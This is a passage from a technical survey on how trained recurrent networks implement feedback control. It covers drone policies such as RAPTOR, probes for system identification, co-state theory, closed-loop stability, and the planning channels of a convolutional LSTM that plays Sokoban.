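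In another mechanism, the effective learning rate depends on recent gradients. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues held the gradient at a constant nonzero value, the GRU settled at a different fixed point for each value, and these points formed an S-shaped curve. Several large gradients in a row move the state toward one end of the curve, where the effective learning rate is lower. Methods such as RMSProp also take smaller steps after large gradients, but they do so by dividing by a running average of the gradient's size, while the GRU moves to a part of its state space where it responds less to the gradient.

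The digit optimizer had a line of fixed points instead of a single one, and the position of its state on that line set the learning rate. Its momentum was spread over several eigenvalues. It also used lower learning rates for some kinds of parameters than for others. The researchers stress that this pattern is only a correlation, and the GRU may have been responding to something else that differed between those kinds of parameters.

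The learned optimizers do better than most trained networks on the tests for feedback control, because their output curves show directly how the response changes with the error. But the GRU, like the PID network, is given its error signal and doesn't have to compute it. To test how much depends on the closed loop, one could feed an optimizer the gradients recorded in a run that started from different parameter values. The schedule would stay the same, since it doesn't use the gradients, but the parameters should no longer reach their best values.

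## What do the hidden states of trained controllers represent?

The motor command that keeps a drone hovering depends on its thrust-to-weight ratio. A drone whose motors can lift four times its weight hovers at a quarter of its maximum thrust, and one whose motors can lift only twice its weight hovers at half. A controller can't determine this ratio from a single reading of height or speed. A recurrent policy (a recurrent network trained to choose actions) could estimate it from how the drone responded to earlier commands and store the estimate in its hidden state.

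On this account, the hidden state holds estimates of the plant's position and motion, and of physical properties such as its strength. On a competing account, a controller needs only the value gradient, which is how much the best achievable future cost would change if the state changed slightly. In feedback control, an estimate of a drone's strength can set a gain because it indicates how hard to push, but it isn't an error signal because it doesn't indicate which way. The value gradient does indicate a direction, and in simple cases it is proportional to the error.

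### One policy for a thousand drones

The best-documented example of the first account is a small gated network. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, trained a single policy to fly almost any quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. It has a GRU layer of 16 units between an input and an output layer, and 2,084 parameters in total. Training had three steps:

1. They generated 1,000 simulated quadrotors with random masses, sizes, motor delays and thrust-to-weight ratios. The ratios ranged from 1.5 to 5.
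2. Reinforcement learning produced a separate teacher for each quadrotor. The teachers have no memory, but they receive the full state, including the motor speeds and any outside force.
3. The GRU, as the student, flew all 1,000 quadrotors. Training reduced the squared difference between its motor commands and those its current quadrotor's teacher would have chosen in the same situation.

After ten warm-up rounds, the student's own commands moved the drone, so it learned in closed loop, unlike the student that Ger and Barak trained in open loop to steer a mass. Eschmann and colleagues tried to train a recurrent policy directly by reinforcement learning but saw no sign of convergence.

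The student receives 22 numbers: its position and velocity relative to the target, its orientation, its rate of rotation and its previous four motor commands. The position error is therefore an input, so the GRU doesn't have to compute it. The GRU doesn't receive any of the drone's physical properties.

The student has to infer those properties to imitate the teachers well. With the thrust curve used in training, a drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 2 hovers at a motor command of 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, while one with a ratio of 4 hovers at 0.44. A student that couldn't tell them apart would do best by choosing the average, about 0.56. The weaker drone would then start to accelerate downward at 2.6 m/s² and the stronger one upward at 4.6 m/s².

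The network learns how the plant behaves, although it is not trained to output any of the plant's physical properties. Engineers call this implicit system identification.

### What a probe finds

Eschmann and colleagues checked whether the GRU had done this by flying each of the 1,000 simulated quadrotors 100 more times and training a linear probe on the hidden states. The probe predicted the thrust-to-weight ratio with an R² of 0.949, accounting for about 95% of the variation, and its typical error was about 0.2. The estimate was roughly right soon after the policy took over a drone, and it kept improving during the flight.

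An experiment on a walking robot shows why the policy might still not use the ratio. Siekmann, Valluri and colleagues trained LSTMs to control Cassie, a two-legged robot (*Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion*, 2020). They trained ten on simulated robots whose joint damping, masses and center of mass varied at random. They trained another ten on a single, unchanging simulated robot, so those networks did not need to learn to identify these properties.

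A decoder estimated most of the properties about equally well from the hidden states of both groups. As in the untrained bandit networks, traces of recent history can be decodable without being useful. Only the forward-backward position of the pelvis's center of mass was easier to decode after varied training, with an average error of 1.77 mm instead of 2.99 mm. Siekmann and colleagues had varied this property the most, and they suspect that the LSTMs learned a gait that tolerated the other variations.

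The varied training clearly helped on the real robot, where all ten LSTMs trained that way walked for at least 40 seconds, while the others averaged 11.7 seconds. But most of the decoding results would have looked the same without it. One could run the same comparison for the drone policy by probing a GRU trained on a single quadrotor.

### Delays and unusually strong motors

Two of the drone experiments come closer to a causal test. The first began after some of the real quadrotors slowly oscillated up and down. These quadrotors received velocity readings directly from a motion-capture system, with a communication delay. When Eschmann and colleagues added a velocity delay of 10 to 30 milliseconds in simulation, simulated quadrotors with different physical properties also oscillated.

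Their explanation is that the policy estimates how strong the drone is by comparing changes in velocity with its own recent commands. A delay would pair each command with the wrong change in velocity and spoil the estimate. But delays can make a feedback loop oscillate even when the controller has no memory. A controller that brakes according to an old velocity reading keeps braking after the drone has stopped, and pushes it back the other way. Testing the teachers, which have no memory, could help separate the two explanations. If a teacher also oscillates when its velocity readings arrive late, the delay alone may be enough to cause the oscillation.

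The second experiment used a simulated quadrotor with a thrust-to-weight ratio of about 12, more than twice the highest ratio in training. The policy kept it stable and followed fast trajectories, but with a substantial height error. When Eschmann and colleagues limited the ratio to 5, the policy tracked very well, so the extra thrust caused the error.

An estimate that can't rise much above 5 would explain this. The drone should hover at a command of about 0.38 when the ratio is 5, but with the same thrust curve it needs only 0.18 when the ratio is 12. However, networks often perform worse outside their training range, whatever their hidden states represent. The result is better evidence about integral action. If the height error was constant, the policy can't have been accumulating it without limit, because then the drone could have settled only at the right height.

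Neither experiment changed the hidden state itself, and Eschmann and colleagues don't report any that did. Suppose a drone with a ratio of 2 is hovering, and an experimenter shifts the GRU's state along the probe's direction until the probe reads 4. If the policy relies on that estimate, the motor command should fall from 0.67 towards 0.44. The drone should then sink until new inputs correct the estimate.

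### Blows, weights and mismatched propellers

Eschmann and colleagues also flew the policy on ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, without adjusting it for any of them. On one small quadrotor, it followed a fast figure-eight with an average error of 0.19 meters, compared with 0.17 meters for a policy trained specifically for that quadrotor. The researchers then disturbed the quadrotors in several ways.

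| Disturbance | Closest experience in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blow from below, tilting the drone past 90° | Starting tilts of up to 90° | Lost height, then recovered |
| Tool resting on top in flight | Random outside forces | No lasting loss of height |
| 1.2 kg of water bottles | Masses from 20 g to 5 kg | Hovered |
| One to three propellers swapped for a different type | None, since all four were always alike | Stable, and followed trajectories |
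| Policy switched on in mid-air at 4.5 m/s | Starting speeds of up to 1 m/s in each direction | Recovered |

Recovery from a blow is weak evidence about the GRU's memory, because the teachers, which have no memory, also learned to recover from large tilts. Recovery may also depend on the policy and the drone as a combined system. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes policies this way and finds stable cycles.

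The resting tool is more informative, because holding the same height under a new load requires a lasting change in the motor commands. The policy could produce that change in at least three ways:

- It could lower its estimate of the thrust-to-weight ratio.
- It could estimate a constant downward force. The teachers received the random outside forces as an input, so the student had to infer them to imitate the teachers.
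- It could accumulate the height error, as integral control does. The accumulator might not even be in the hidden state. The policy receives its previous motor commands, so it could output the last command plus a small multiple of the current error.

Moving the target after the tool is in place could distinguish the first mechanism from the other two. Under the first, the policy treats the drone as weaker, so it should respond to the same height error with a larger change in its commands than before. Under the other two, the baseline command would rise but the response to a new error would stay much the same.

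The policy was trained on 5-second sequences, yet it flew real drones for several minutes, until their batteries ran out. A drone's strength changes little in that time, so the GRU can keep inferring it from recent responses and doesn't need to retain information from the start of the flight. The *RAPTOR* page of PX4, an open-source flight controller, now lists the policy as an experimental module.

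### Wiping the memory of a robot hand

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes a crude intervention on the memory of an LSTM policy, which OpenAI had trained on simulated hands and cubes with widely varying properties. In 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand repeatedly flipped a cube, the first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which averaged about 4 seconds. When the researchers reset the hidden state mid-trial, the next flip took longer, and the policy then sped up again. The cube and hand hadn't changed, so the LSTM must have been using something in its memory.

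In another test, they kept the memory but drew new physical properties for the hand and cube. The policy again slowed down and recovered, but this time it was more likely to fail. A memory fitted to the old properties may therefore be worse than an empty one. The failures may also have increased because trials with difficult properties tend to end early. Those still running after ten flips have mostly easy properties, and drawing new ones brings the difficult ones back.

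The researchers also trained small nonlinear probes to predict whether a property was above or below its average. Accuracy started near chance (50%) and rose above 80% for the cube's size, but reached only 50–60% for its mass. A similar policy that tossed a block to turn it stored more information about mass, which matters more for tossing. The information about cube size stopped increasing after about 5 seconds, when the memory held roughly 0.9 bits of a possible 3. The LSTM seems to have kept only a rough estimate of the properties that affected its task.

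### Different drones, same memory

The data may allow only a rough estimate. A heavy drone with strong motors can respond to commands exactly as a light one with weak motors does, so a controller can infer the ratio of thrust to weight but not thrust or weight separately. It therefore makes more sense to probe for the ratio than for mass.

Zhang, Zhang and Mueller (2026), in *Interpreting Control Latents for System Identification via Conditional Flow Matching*, studied this problem in a quadrotor policy that compresses its recent history into eight numbers. They trained one decoder to turn those numbers into a single best guess for 19 physical parameters, and another to produce many sets of parameters that could each be right. A single guess tends towards an average of the possible answers, which may not itself be a valid answer. For example, if only the product of two parameters matters,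 1 and 4 fit as well as 4 and 1, but averaging them gives 2.5 and 2.5, whose product is 6.25 instead of 4.

To compare the decoders, Zhang and colleagues put the decoded parameters into a conventional controller and measured how closely its motor commands correlated with the policy's. On a fast figure-eight, the correlation was 0.72 for the decoder that produced many answers and 0.08 for the one that produced a single guess. When they attached a 100-gram weight off-center during a hover, the eight numbers shifted abruptly. The correlation in that test was 0.81 for the first decoder and 0.61 for the second.

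This is good evidence that the policy's memory tracks how the drone behaves, and that it is a mistake to read that memory as one set of physical constants. It isn't evidence that such a memory develops on its own, because part of the training loss rewarded an encoding from which a decoder could recover the physical parameters.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes this kind of memory as encoding how behavior should change, without accurately recovering friction or payload. What would a controller store if it kept only what its next action depended on?

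### The co-state

Optimal control theory has a precise candidate, called the co-state. It can be worked out by hand for a plant whose position $x$ changes at whatever rate $u$ the controller chooses. Being away from zero costs $2x^2$ per unit of time, and acting costs $\tfrac12 u^2$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = u, \qquad \text{total cost} = \int_0^\infty \Big(2x^2 + \tfrac12 u^2\Big)\,dt$$

The lowest total cost any controller can achieve from position $x$ is $V(x) = x^2$. The co-state $\lambda$ is the slope of this function, $2x$. At $x = 3$ the co-state is 6, so moving the plant 0.1 further from zero would add about 0.6 to the future cost.

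Pontryagin's principle says how to choose an action once the co-state is known. Each action has a cost now, and it also moves the plant, which changes the future cost. Multiplying the plant's rate of change by the co-state puts a price on that movement. The best action minimizes the sum of the two, called the control-Hamiltonian:

$$H = 2x^2 + \tfrac12 u^2 + \lambda u$$

At $x = 3$, the part that depends on the action is $\tfrac12 u^2 + 6u$, which is lowest at $u = -6$. In general, the best action here is $-\lambda = -2x$. This is proportional control, and the co-state $\lambda$ is twice the error $x$. A network whose hidden state encoded the co-state would therefore encode a scaled error, and its action would oppose that error.

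The co-state also follows an equation of its own. For a plant whose rate of change $\dot x$ depends on its state and the action, with a cost $q(x)$ for being in state $x$, the equation is

$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt} = -\nabla q(x) - (\nabla_x \dot x)\,\lambda$$

In the example, $\nabla q$ is $4x$ and $\dot x$ doesn't depend on $x$, so $\lambda$ changes at a rate of $-4x$. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, point out that this looks like the update of a recurrent network, with one term driven by the plant's state, which the network could get from its input, and another that multiplies the old value. They prove that if a network observes the full state, has the right weights and starts from the right value, its hidden state can follow the co-state exactly (up to a fixed linear transformation) and its actions are optimal.

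A network that copies the co-state equation needs an accurate starting value. Suppose a network in the example acts with $u = -\lambda$, but its initial $\lambda$ is wrong by 0.01. The error grows as $e^{2t}$, and after 5 units of time the plant is about 55 away from where it should be. Networks normally start from a hidden state of zero, so a useful controller would also have to use its observations to correct the stored value.

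Leeftink and colleagues include such a correction when they extend the theory to noisy, partial observations. For a linear plant with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, the memory holds the Kalman filter's estimate multiplied by a fixed matrix, so the network's update includes the filter's correction. The two accounts of the hidden state are hard to tell apart here, because a linear probe that can read the state estimate can also read the co-state.

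### Which cells fit the theory

The theory applies exactly to what Leeftink and colleagues call co-state policies. In these policies, the new hidden state must be an affine function of the old one, meaning the old state times a matrix, plus a vector. The matrix and vector may depend on the current observation and action, but not on the hidden state.

Standard LSTMs and GRUs don't meet this condition, because their gates and candidates are nonlinear functions of the previous hidden state. The simplified versions minGRU and minLSTM do meet it, because their gates depend only on the input. So do newer linear recurrent models, including the LRU, S4D, S5, S6, Mamba-2 and DeltaNet. The same condition lets a computer process all the steps of a sequence in parallel.

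The proof doesn't cover a GRU that fails the condition, but such a GRU could still carry a co-state approximately. Whether it does is an empirical question.

### A test with a ceiling

Leeftink and colleagues tested six kinds of network on the FitzHugh–Nagumo system, a simplified model of a firing nerve cell:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = v - \frac{v^3}{3} - w + u, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = v$$

Without control, the system oscillates. The policy must bring both variables to zero at low cost, using actions between −1 and 1. It observes only $v$ (scaled by half), so it has to infer $w$ from the past.

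They calculated 500 optimal trajectories and their co-states numerically. Separately, they trained policies with 64 hidden units by reinforcement learning, ten for each kind of network, and ran them from the same starting points. They then fitted a linear model to predict the optimal co-state from the hidden state, and tested it on held-out trajectories.

The resulting R² means little without a comparison, because the co-state depends on the state. A linear model given the true values of $v$ and $w$ predicted the co-state with an R² of 0.870. A network could therefore reach about 0.87 by tracking the state perfectly, without any optimal-control structure in its memory. Leeftink and colleagues recalculated this state-only R² for the states that each policy visited.

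They also trained versions with an additional loss. In the kind of reinforcement learning they used, a second network, the critic, learns to predict future reward. The slope of the critic's prediction with respect to the observation approximates the value gradient, and the additional loss trains the policy to form a hidden state from which a linear layer can read that slope.

| Network | Co-state policy? | R², reward only | Compared with ceiling | R², with added loss | Compared with ceiling |
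|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | no | 0.727 | −0.140 | 0.932 | +0.066 |
| GRU | no | 0.870 | +0.003 | 0.950 | +0.088 |
| minGRU | yes | 0.885 | +0.024 | 0.915 | +0.055 |
| minLSTM | yes | 0.864 | +0.003 | 0.920 | +0.060 |
| LRU | yes | 0.865 | +0.008 | 0.867 | +0.033 |
| S6 | yes | 0.909 | +0.049 | 0.920 | +0.060 |

Trained on reward alone, the GRU scored an R² of 0.870, almost exactly what it would have scored by tracking the state, so this result isn't strong support for the co-state account. The LSTM scored much lower, and its hidden state also predicted the true state least accurately, with an R² of 0.810 compared with 0.929 for the GRU. Only S6 clearly exceeded the score expected from tracking the state, so belonging to the right class wasn't enough either.

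The added loss raised the LSTM and the GRU well above the ceiling, and the GRU scored highest. These gated networks can therefore carry optimal-control structure that goes beyond a linear reading of the state, but training on reward alone didn't produce it.

Even a score above the ceiling would not establish that the hidden state represents the co-state. A hidden state of 64 nonlinear units may contain terms like $v^3$, perhaps because they help to infer $w$, and a linear probe could combine such terms to predict the co-state well. The probe may also be partly detecting the action. In this task, the best action is −10 times the first component of the co-state whenever that value is within the action limits, and the policies compute their actions as a linear function of the hidden state. A nearly optimal policy must therefore make that component linearly readable at those times.

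The added loss also improved the policies on harder tasks. When Leeftink and colleagues trained LSTMs, GRUs and S6 networks to make two simulated humanoid robots walk, it raised the average reward for all three networks on both robots and stabilized the GRU's training on one of them. The benefit may come from a better estimate of the state, which would help any controller, rather than from the co-state itself. On the FitzHugh–Nagumo system, the same loss made the true state easier to read from the LSTM and the GRU.

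### When the plant's strength is unknown

In the two accounts, the controllers lack different information. In the FitzHugh–Nagumo task, a hidden variable changes over time, but an action always has the same effect. The drone policy can observe most of the drone's state but has to discover how strongly its actions affect the drone.

The second kind of ignorance, about the plant's strength, is hard to fit into the co-state theory. A co-state policy converts its memory into an action using weights that may depend on the current observation but not on the memory. If the policy has to store the plant's strength in its memory, those weights depend on the memory too, unless the hidden state already contains the product of the co-state and the strength.

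A policy trained only to act may not need to represent the two separately. Suppose the plant in the earlier example moves at a rate of $b\,u$, where $b$ is its strength. The lowest achievable cost becomes $x^2/b$, the co-state $\lambda$ becomes $2x/b$, and the best action is $-b\lambda$, which is still $-2x$. Doubling $b$ halves the co-state but leaves the best action unchanged, so a policy could act perfectly on every such plant without storing the co-state or $b$.

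## What happens when a trained recurrent policy is disturbed?

Eschmann and colleagues trained a drone policy that recovered from hard blows, but whether a disturbance dies away in a closed loop depends on the plant as well as the network.

### Stability belongs to the loop

For a linear network and a linear plant, Ger and Barak combine the two into a single update:

$$\begin{bmatrix} x_{t+1}\\ h_{t+1}\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix} A & B z^\top\\ m C A & W\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} x_t\\ h_t\end{bmatrix}$$

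The matrix $A$ describes how the plant's state $x$ changes on its own, and $W$ does the same for the hidden state $h$. The upper right block carries the network's actions to the plant, and the lower left block carries measurements back to the network. The eigenvalues of the whole matrix determine whether the loop is stable, and they can be very different from those of $A$ and $W$.

Two small examples show this. The plant and the network each have a single number as their state, so each has one eigenvalue. The third column gives the product of the two connections between them. This product is negative in both rows, so the feedback opposes a disturbance.

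| Plant alone | Network alone | Product of connections | Eigenvalues of the loop | Disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.25 | 0.9 ± 0.5i (size 1.03) | grow by 3% per step |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | −0.2 | 0.8 ± 0.33i (size 0.87) | shrink by 13% per step |

In the first row, each part would recover from a push on its own, but together they overshoot by more each time. In the second, the network's state would diverge on its own, but the loop through the plant prevents this. Ger and Barak's mass controller resembled the first row early in training, when the network's memory of its past faded almost immediately on its own but the loop was unstable.

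*Local Dynamics in Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) makes the same point about ungated networks whose output feeds directly back as an input. A network that is stable while this input stays constant may become unstable when the loop closes. Likewise, an LSTM that meets Terzi and colleagues' stability conditions can still be part of an unstable loop.

In *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023) found that the network dynamics of fragile recurrent controllers had more fixed points with unstable directions than those of robust controllers. Robots run by the fragile controllers also balanced worse when told to stand in place.

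### Policies that settle into cycles

Li and colleagues studied the joint state of policy and environment in two kinds of task. In one, an agent crosses a maze on a 10-by-10 grid and sees only the 3-by-3 block of cells around it. In the other, the agent plays Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels, and sees the screen. The policies were GRUs, ungated networks and Mamba models, a newer design whose gates depend only on the input. They trained some policies with policy gradients, which use the gradient of the expected reward, and others with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and favor those that increase the reward.

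Each trial repeats the same maze or level for several episodes. When the agent reaches the goal, it goes back to the start but keeps its hidden state, so it can use what it learned in earlier episodes. Eventually it repeats the same route, and its hidden state traces a closed loop once per episode, returning to within about 0.00001 of where it began.

To find out whether these loops are stable, Li and colleagues ran two copies of the same system with a tiny difference between them. If $\delta_t$ is the distance between the copies at step $t$, the finite-time Lyapunov indicator is the average logarithm of its growth per step:

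$$\lambda = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\ln\frac{\delta_{t+k+1}}{\delta_{t+k}} = \frac{1}{K-1}\ln\frac{\delta_{t+K}}{\delta_t}$$

The distances in between cancel, so only the first and last matter. Li and colleagues used $K = 1{,}000$. An indicator of −0.01 means the distance shrinks by about 1% per step, so less than 0.005% of it is left after all 1,000 steps. A positive indicator means the copies move apart.

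The indicator was mostly negative for trained GRUs in the mazes and in the game Jumper, and for trained Mamba models in Jumper, but it was positive for networks with random weights. Li and colleagues also disturbed the hidden state or the environment more strongly, and the hidden state usually left its loop briefly and then returned. Returning took much longer in the games Bossfight and Bigfish, where the agent has to react to moving enemies or fish and so rarely sees the same sequence twice.

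### Any contracting network follows a periodic input

Li and colleagues' explanation for the loops needs few assumptions about the policy. Every episode starts from the same place, so the network receives nearly the same observations each time, and its input is nearly periodic. Suppose the network is contracting, so that each step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most some $c < 1$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the distance is multiplied by at most $c^T$. Exactly one state at the start of an episode then leads back to itself at the start of the next, and the network converges to it from any other starting state over successive episodes.

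A leaky accumulator, $h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t$, also recovers from disturbances. If its input repeats the pattern 1, 0, 0, its state settles into the cycle 1.14, 0.57, 0.29. If we push the state to 10 at the end of one period, it is 1.5 at the end of the next, then 0.44, then 0.30. The accumulator has a stable loop and an indicator of −0.69, but it has no target and can't influence its input. So contraction is evidence of stability, but it doesn't show that a network computes an error.

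Some of the recovery may not come from the policy, because sending the agent back to the start erases any error in its position. In their wider set of tests, Li and colleagues disturbed only the hidden state and left the observations otherwise unchanged, so a network can pass those tests by forgetting the disturbance.

The paper argues that resets alone can't explain the loops, because a real loop's actions must lead to the observations that sustain it. To test this, the researchers recorded the observations from one repeating route and fed them to a GRU starting from 100,000 random hidden states. Many states settled into "ghost orbits", which were stable under the recorded input but produced the wrong actions. Only a few tight clusters of states produced the right actions.

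The ghost orbits also show that the GRU isn't contracting everywhere, because a network that contracts everywhere would have only one cycle for a given input. The GRU can therefore use different cycles to store different information while still removing small disturbances around each one. But self-sustaining actions are weaker evidence of feedback control than they seem, because an agent that had memorized "right, right, up" would also produce them in a fixed maze. A better test would be to move the agent one cell off its route mid-episode, in various directions, and check whether its next actions depend on where it lands.

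### What the loops encode

Similar routes had similar loops. Li and colleagues measured the distances between routes and the distances between the centers of the corresponding loops, and the two sets had correlations of 0.95 for Mamba in mazes, 0.85 for Mamba in Jumper and 0.75 for a GRU in Jumper. The match could partly reflect the inputs, since similar routes produce similar observations. Their control doesn't rule this out, because it used random states adjusted to give the right actions, and observations had no effect on those states. An untrained network given the same observations would be a better comparison.

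An intervention provides stronger evidence that the policy uses this information. A GRU usually needed about 250 steps to settle on a route in a new maze, but only about 50 when Li and colleagues started it with the hidden state from an established loop. It still needed about 50 when they kept only the hidden-state directions that best matched the route and randomized the rest, but about 250 when they randomized those directions instead. The hidden state therefore contains a usable memory of the route, though the experiment doesn't show whether the GRU compares its position with that route.

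### High rewards without convergence

A policy can also perform well in a loop that doesn't contract. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) measured Lyapunov exponents, the long-run version of Li and colleagues' indicator, for simulated bodies that move continuously. One of their agents was Dreamer V3, whose memory is a GRU. They changed the body's initial state by 0.0001 and tracked the effect for 1,000 steps.

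Dreamer V3 had positive exponents on all seven tasks. On the task of keeping a two-legged walker standing, it scored 973 out of 1,000 and had an exponent of 0.169. At that rate, a difference of 0.0001 grows to 1 after about 55 steps. Two kinds of agent without memory also had positive exponents on the harder tasks, so recurrence isn't the only possible cause. When no agent acted, the exponent was zero.

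When Dreamer V3 balanced a pole on a cart, its paths diverged but stayed within a region that earned high rewards. A controller can therefore keep a pole up without returning the cart and pole to the same path. The decay of every disturbance is neither necessary for regulating one quantity nor enough to show regulation.

On the walking tasks, the divergence still meant that a tiny change in the starting state could greatly reduce the reward. Young and Pugeault trained Dreamer V3 with a penalty on how much its own predictions of the future varied. The penalty lowered the exponent for standing to 0.065, which is still positive, and improved performance with noisy observations on four of six tasks.

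### Rotating activity with no recurrent connections

Neuroscientists have had a similar problem interpreting trajectories. When a monkey reaches for something, the combined activity of neurons in its motor cortex tends to rotate, and many researchers took this as a sign that connections within the motor cortex generate the movement. The commentary *Motor Control* explains that an earlier recurrent network, trained to generate the motor activity for a movement, had also produced rotations.

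Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues tested this interpretation in *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* (2021), using an ungated network that controlled a simulated arm. The network had two layers of 500 tanh units, operated six muscles, and received the joint angles, joint velocities and muscle activity after a 50-millisecond delay. In one task, a load pushed the hand about 3 centimeters away and the network had to bring it back. In another, the network reached for a target.

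A version trained without any recurrent connections also learned both tasks. The table shows how much of the variation in the activity's rate of change (R²) was explained by a fitted matrix that allows only rotations, as a measure of rotation.

| Task | With recurrent connections | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position against a load | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Reach for a target | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Follow a target at constant speed | 0.13 | 0.13 |

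The arm's movement can produce the rotation. When a load disturbs the arm, its velocity changes before its position, so a plot of one against the other curves around. A network that passes these signals on will also have rotating activity. Most of the rotation disappeared at constant speed, where velocity and position no longer have this relationship.

Reviewers of the paper by Kalidindi and colleagues pointed out that the units in the first version of the non-recurrent network were leaky, so they kept some of their previous activity. Removing the leak barely changed the results. One reviewer also argued that the loop through the arm works as a kind of recurrence, because the network's past output affects its present input. Rotation therefore doesn't show whether the dynamics come from the network, the arm or the loop between them.

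*Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found a larger role for recurrence than the earlier study did. A recurrent network of 512 units was trained to move a robot arm with artificial muscles. Its activity showed clear rotations, while a feedforward network had much weaker ones and controlled the arm less well. The inputs may explain some of the difference between the studies, since these networks received positions, muscle lengths and joint angles but apparently no velocities. After three muscles failed, the recurrent controller still reached targets to within 5 millimeters without retraining.

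Chen and colleagues also drove the arm with only the rotating part of the activity. The arm moved at nearly a right angle to the reach, and they suggest that the rotations correct its path. But a sideways movement is a correction only if it goes toward the intended path. One could test this by pushing the arm to one side and then the other, and checking whether the sideways movement reverses.

A more direct test is to remove the feedback. In *See and Copy* (2022), a recurrent network moved a simulated arm to draw shapes. Without feedback from the arm, it still drew roughly the right shape but gradually drifted away from the target. The network could generate the basic movement by itself, and feedback mostly kept the drawing on target.

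### A network that receives its own error

In *Feedback control guides credit assignment in recurrent neural networks*, Kaleb, Feulner and colleagues (2024) trained an ungated network of 400 units to produce the velocity of a simulated reach. At every step, the network received the position error as an input, $\varepsilon = p^* - p$, the difference between where the hand should have been and where it was. This input came through separate connections with learned weights, $W^{fb}$. In a quarter of the training trials, a brief pulse disturbed the movement, which encouraged the network to use the error.

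After training a network, Kaleb and colleagues rotated the targets by 30 degrees without changing the instructions it received. The network corrected its path during the first reach, but failed to when they switched the feedback off. Larger rotations produced a stronger feedback signal.

The correction works because the feedback changes the activity in roughly the direction that reduces the error fastest. If the loss is $L = \tfrac12\|\varepsilon\|^2$ and the velocity is $W^o a$ plus a constant, where $a$ is the activity, the immediate effect of the activity on the loss over a step of length $\Delta t$ is

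$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = -\Delta t\,(W^o)^\top \varepsilon$$

Suppose one unit moves the hand right with an output weight of 2 and another moves it left with a weight of −1. If the hand is too far left, the best small change raises the first unit's activity and lowers the second's by half as much. The feedback connections can deliver this change if $W^{fb}$ points in the same direction as $(W^o)^\top$, and training approximately aligned them. Kaleb and colleagues found that during the movement, the feedback signal also matched well with the full gradient for the trial, which includes later effects.

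Training the weights usually starts from this gradient, so the two meanings of "error" nearly coincide here. In a second experiment, the same signal corrected activity during each reach and guided changes to the recurrent weights. Each weight changed according to the error reaching its unit and a fading trace of recent activity. This rule estimates how much each weight contributed to the error, a problem called credit assignment. After a few hundred trials, the network could make the rotated reaches with the feedback off.

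Leaving the feedback on during learning made this simple rule more accurate. The rule largely ignores the effect of past activity on present activity through the recurrent connections, and the feedback reduced that effect.

The network counteracts its error and depends on the closed loop, so it meets much of the standard for feedback control. But Kaleb and colleagues designed the path that carries the error, and the subtraction takes place outside the network, so training determined only how the network used the result.

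Kalidindi and colleagues' reaching network is better suited to testing for a learned comparison, because it receives the target and the arm's position as separate inputs. One could shift both inputs by the same small amount. If the network responds to the difference between them, the muscle commands should stay nearly the same.

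## How does a gated network revise a plan that runs into an obstacle?

A reaching arm can correct its path as it moves, but in the puzzle game Sokoban one wrong move can make a level unsolvable, so a good player has to find mistakes in a plan before acting on it. Some gated networks learn to do this, and researchers have worked out much of how one of them does it.

### The game and the network

In Sokoban, an agent walks around a walled grid and must push every box onto a target. It can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck there. To push a box right, the agent must stand on the square to the box's left. The standard levels are 10 by 10 squares, including a border of walls, and have four boxes and four targets.

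*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the design, a convolutional LSTM with a set of LSTM cells at every square of the board. All squares share the same weights. The gates and candidates at each square receive input from the 3-by-3 block around it, so information usually travels one square per update. Each of the three layers has 32 cells per square, so its state consists of 32 maps of the board, called channels.

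The network runs all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. Every layer receives the picture of the board at every tick, and the top layer's output feeds into the bottom layer at the next tick. A final feedforward part turns the top layer's state into a move. The network is trained by reinforcement learning, without being given the rules of the game or a search procedure. It is rewarded for putting boxes on targets and finishing the level, with a small penalty per step.

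Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analyzed one such network, which solves 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of medium-difficulty ones. Its cells differ from the standard LSTM only in the output gate, which uses tanh instead of a sigmoid. The gate therefore lies between −1 and 1 and can reverse the sign of what it passes. Suppose the cell starts at 0, the candidate is 0.8 and the input gate is 0.9. The cell then holds 0.72, which tanh reduces to 0.62. An output gate of 0.8 produces a hidden state of 0.49, while one of −0.8 produces −0.49. With the sigmoid that Guez and colleagues used, a positive cell can't produce a negative output.

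To find out which parts of the cell matter, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced each part with its average value at the first tick of every move. The solve rate fell by 2.7% when they replaced the forget gate and by 21.3% when they replaced the cell state. When they replaced the candidate, the input gate, the output gate or the hidden state, the network could not solve any level.

So the cell's direct memory path, the usual explanation for an LSTM's long memory, carries little of the information that passes from one move to the next. Most of it passes through the hidden state and the recurrent weights, as in an ungated network. This fits an earlier finding by Guez and colleagues that a version with an output gate but no cell state did nearly as well as the full design. A version without any gates was unstable.

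### A plan drawn on the board

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own network of this design and used linear probes to look for plans in it. From the 32 cell values at one square, a probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. It did far better than a probe that received the board itself. Across the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

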